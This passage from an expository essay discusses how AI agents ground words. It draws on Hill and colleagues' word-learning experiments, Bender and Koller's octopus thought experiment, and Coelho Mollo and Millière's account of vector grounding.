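*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested which of these two links a simulated agent would form. The agent started with random weights in a 3D room containing two rotating objects. It received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and had to walk up to the matching object and bump into it. It gained 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for the wrong one. It learned 56 words, including 40 for shapes and 10 for colours. The named object was always in the room and the other one varied,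 so counting which objects appeared with each word would be enough to work out most of these names, as in Messenger's multi-combination games.

For the test, the agent also learned a nonsense word, such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil. Nothing else in training was black or a pencil. The agent then received the word "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork.

| Other words the agent had learned | What it tended to choose for "dax" |
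|---|---|
| 8 colour words, no shape words | The object with the same colour |
| 8 colour words and 8 shape words | The object with the same colour |
| 20 shape words, no colour words | The object with the same shape |

Even with equal numbers of colour and shape words, the agent was biased towards colour, perhaps because its pixel input encodes colour directly. Young children usually take a new name to refer to an object's shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that this may come as much from the many shape words children hear, at least in America, as from anything innate.

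Neither choice is a mistake. Both links held every time in training, as shape and position did for the stars and moons, and nothing else in the agent's experience settles what "dax" means. A test can mark one answer as wrong only because English speakers agree about how to use "pencil" and "black". So part of what people mean by understanding a word is using it as other speakers do in cases the learner hasn't met yet.

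Whether a link between a word and a movement counts as a shortcut also depends on the word. When Hill and colleagues measured activity inside trained agents, they found that the agents relied much less on the visual part of the network for direction words such as "left" than for other words. They take this as a sign that the agent grounds such words more in action than in vision. Linking "left" to turning left is appropriate because the turn is a good part of what an instruction with "left" requires in that room, whereas linking "red" to a movement is a defect.

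### When a test should remove what a speaker knows

Another objection is that competent speakers rely on what they already know, so a test that takes away an agent's priors by using random codes or arbitrary symbols may measure how quickly it learns a new language instead of how well it comprehends one. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener can't work out what to do from the words alone, and has to know the portraits of Napoleon with a hand inside his coat.

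Prior knowledge also makes learning easier. Hill and colleagues trained one agent on 2 words and another on 20, then taught both a larger vocabulary. Both had already learned to see and to move around the room, but the agent that knew 20 words learned the new ones faster. The players Dubey and colleagues tested had a similar advantage when the pictures were familiar.

This objection defeats the common inference that a model doesn't understand a puzzle if it fails a version with renamed actions. A good reader of English may likewise be unable to read a page in cipher. But the objection doesn't rule out that a model relies entirely on its priors, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done when it let the farmers keep their goods.

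The best reply is that someone who understands language uses priors but can act against them when the text requires it. Someone who understands "put the bowl on the stove" can do it in a kitchen where the bowl has always gone into the drawer. An experimenter can therefore test for understanding by leaving every prior in place and choosing a text that conflicts with one of them. Removing the priors would spoil this test, because a robot with no habit of using the drawer has nothing to override.

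Which priors to remove depends on the question:

- To find out whether an agent can learn names by acting, an experimenter has to remove any link between names and symbols that it already has, and equalise the counts.
- To find out whether it can also learn how words relate to each other, the experimenter has to do without a pretrained language model.
- To find out whether a model can plan from the stated rules, unfamiliar names help, though the model may still recognise the puzzle.
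- To find out whether a robot follows its instructions or a model uses a picture, the priors should stay, and the right answer should differ from the one they suggest.
- To find out whether a model knows what an ordinary word means, the word has to stay, since a code would remove the very thing under test.

One weakness of conflict tests is that a sensible person may treat a strange instruction as a slip of the tongue, since listeners normally try to work out what a speaker intends. The conflicting instruction therefore has to be clearly possible, and preferably as ordinary as the one it replaces.

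### The octopus

Even an agent that passed every test in the table might lack something that understanding requires. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent is about an actual window, so a learner needs access to something besides language. They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page and sounds, and argue that a system trained only on form can't learn M.

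Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks are. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it much the same question.

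Bender and Koller give two shorter examples of the same point. A model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs and outputs, can't be expected to run a program, nor can one trained on English texts and unrelated photographs be expected to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, and say the unfairness is intentional because it shows what the training data lack.

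The argument doesn't apply to most agents in this field. EMMA receives rewards, and robot policies receive images and demonstrated movements. Bender and Koller accept that a learner with such data could learn meaning to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. They also allow that a text-only model might help a larger system learn meaning without having learned it itself, which fits BERT's role in EMMA quite well.

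Their concession about Java is harder to limit to special cases. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which list inputs with the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use them only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. This seems too strict, because a model learning to predict the text of a unit test does better when it predicts the right output, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. Ordinary text also contains questions with their answers and predictions with their outcomes, so the line between form and evidence about the world is less sharp than it must be for the thought experiment to work.

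Their evidence from children is mixed too. They cite studies in which Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, and toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a name when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Smith and Yu's infants were younger and learned from slides and a loudspeaker, with their mothers' eyes shut. Looking slightly longer at a shape takes less than knowing its name, so the findings may be compatible. But Smith and Yu's results count against the idea that every early step requires shared attention.

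Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. By 2023, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Many chatbots have had training beyond text prediction, so their success doesn't refute the argument directly. But Bender and Koller also said that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as one trained on translations, they might conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, no score on a text task could count against their view, and the dispute is about what understanding requires besides a good score.

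### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in final form in 2026, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière change the octopus thought experiment so that the people on the islands may never notice the switch. They then ask whether the octopus's words, or those of a language model, could still refer to coconuts.

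People use "grounding" to mean five different things. The word "dog" can be linked to actual dogs (referential grounding), to a stored image of a dog (sensorimotor), to words such as "pet" and "furry" (relational), to what another speaker means by it (communicative), or to a database of facts about dogs (epistemic). The last four only connect one representation to another, so they leave open how any of those representations came to be about the world.

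A thought experiment shows why they don't treat the senses as special. Suppose implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to many sights and sounds of dogs. But like a language model, it would have only data that other creatures produced by interacting with the world. So sensory links are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

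For Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

The second condition makes error possible. A state with the job of detecting fire is mistaken if it becomes active when there is no fire. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken because it has no such job.

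They argue that language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world its writers live in, and most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have said or written. The selection can come from fine-tuning, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. Internal states that help the model give true answers are kept because of the information they carry. More tentatively, they suggest that training on text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, and changing those states changes the moves it predicts.

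They don't think resemblance between a model's vectors and the world is enough. Language models arrange colour words roughly as the colours themselves are arranged, but it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two structures. They make a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may depend entirely on how they relate to other expressions. If so, a model could learn "not" from text alone, though many of the models tested with pictures have trouble with it.

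Whether a robot's states meet the two conditions depends on its training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard recent vision-language-action models as promising cases, because some of the models' states survive training by helping to choose successful actions. In GR00T's training, however, the word "red" went with both the red object and the lower position, so a state that tracked either color or position would have been equally useful, and the history of selection doesn't settle which one the state represents. If every demonstration in a kitchen puts the bowl in the drawer, training doesn't select for a state that tracks what the instruction names.

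An experimenter can tell the candidates apart by moving the object or by changing the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict the effects of intervening on an internal state. The masking experiments on π0.5 provide this kind of evidence, because the model stopped reaching for moved objects when the path through the image tokens was cut.

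Critics disagree about whether such conditions are enough. In a comment on the philosophers' own summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, holds that no causal description can capture understanding, and gives the example of a thermometer, which tracks temperature without understanding it. If Stegemann is right, none of the designs in the table could provide evidence for or against understanding, because they all measure causes and effects. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

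Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with referential grounding understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what use such grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. One reasonable answer is that grounding may be a necessary part of understanding, because an agent whose word "red" stands for a downward movement has misunderstood the word.

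### If reliable use is enough

Some people would accept reliable use of language as enough for understanding. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed crediting a machine with thought if a judge couldn't tell its written conversation from a person's, and philosophers often sum up a related view of language as "meaning is use". Bender and Koller take "use" to mean what people do with words to convey intents to each other, and they object to reading it as how words are distributed in a collection of texts.

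The undetectable octopus uses "coconut" perfectly in conversation, but it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects on the beach. Picking out a coconut is one of the ordinary uses of the word, so even on this view the octopus has mastered only part of the word's use. The tests with grids, photographs and robots measure the other part, and Harnad's behavioural criterion includes both.

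If using words well is enough for understanding, shortcuts matter because they make that use unreliable outside the test, and the remedy is to test more widely. Bender and Koller recommend something similar for a different reason. They argue that a word's conventional meaning doesn't change from task to task, so a system that has captured it should do well on several tasks.

Understanding then comes in degrees and has to be described separately for each word. With help, π0.5 can find the milk in a new place but not the BBQ sauce. Someone who thinks reliable use is sufficient for understanding only needs to report such facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also want to know why training kept the internal states responsible for this behavior. Bender and Koller would ask whether the agent had recovered what the speaker intended, which a request for milk tests only in the simplest way.
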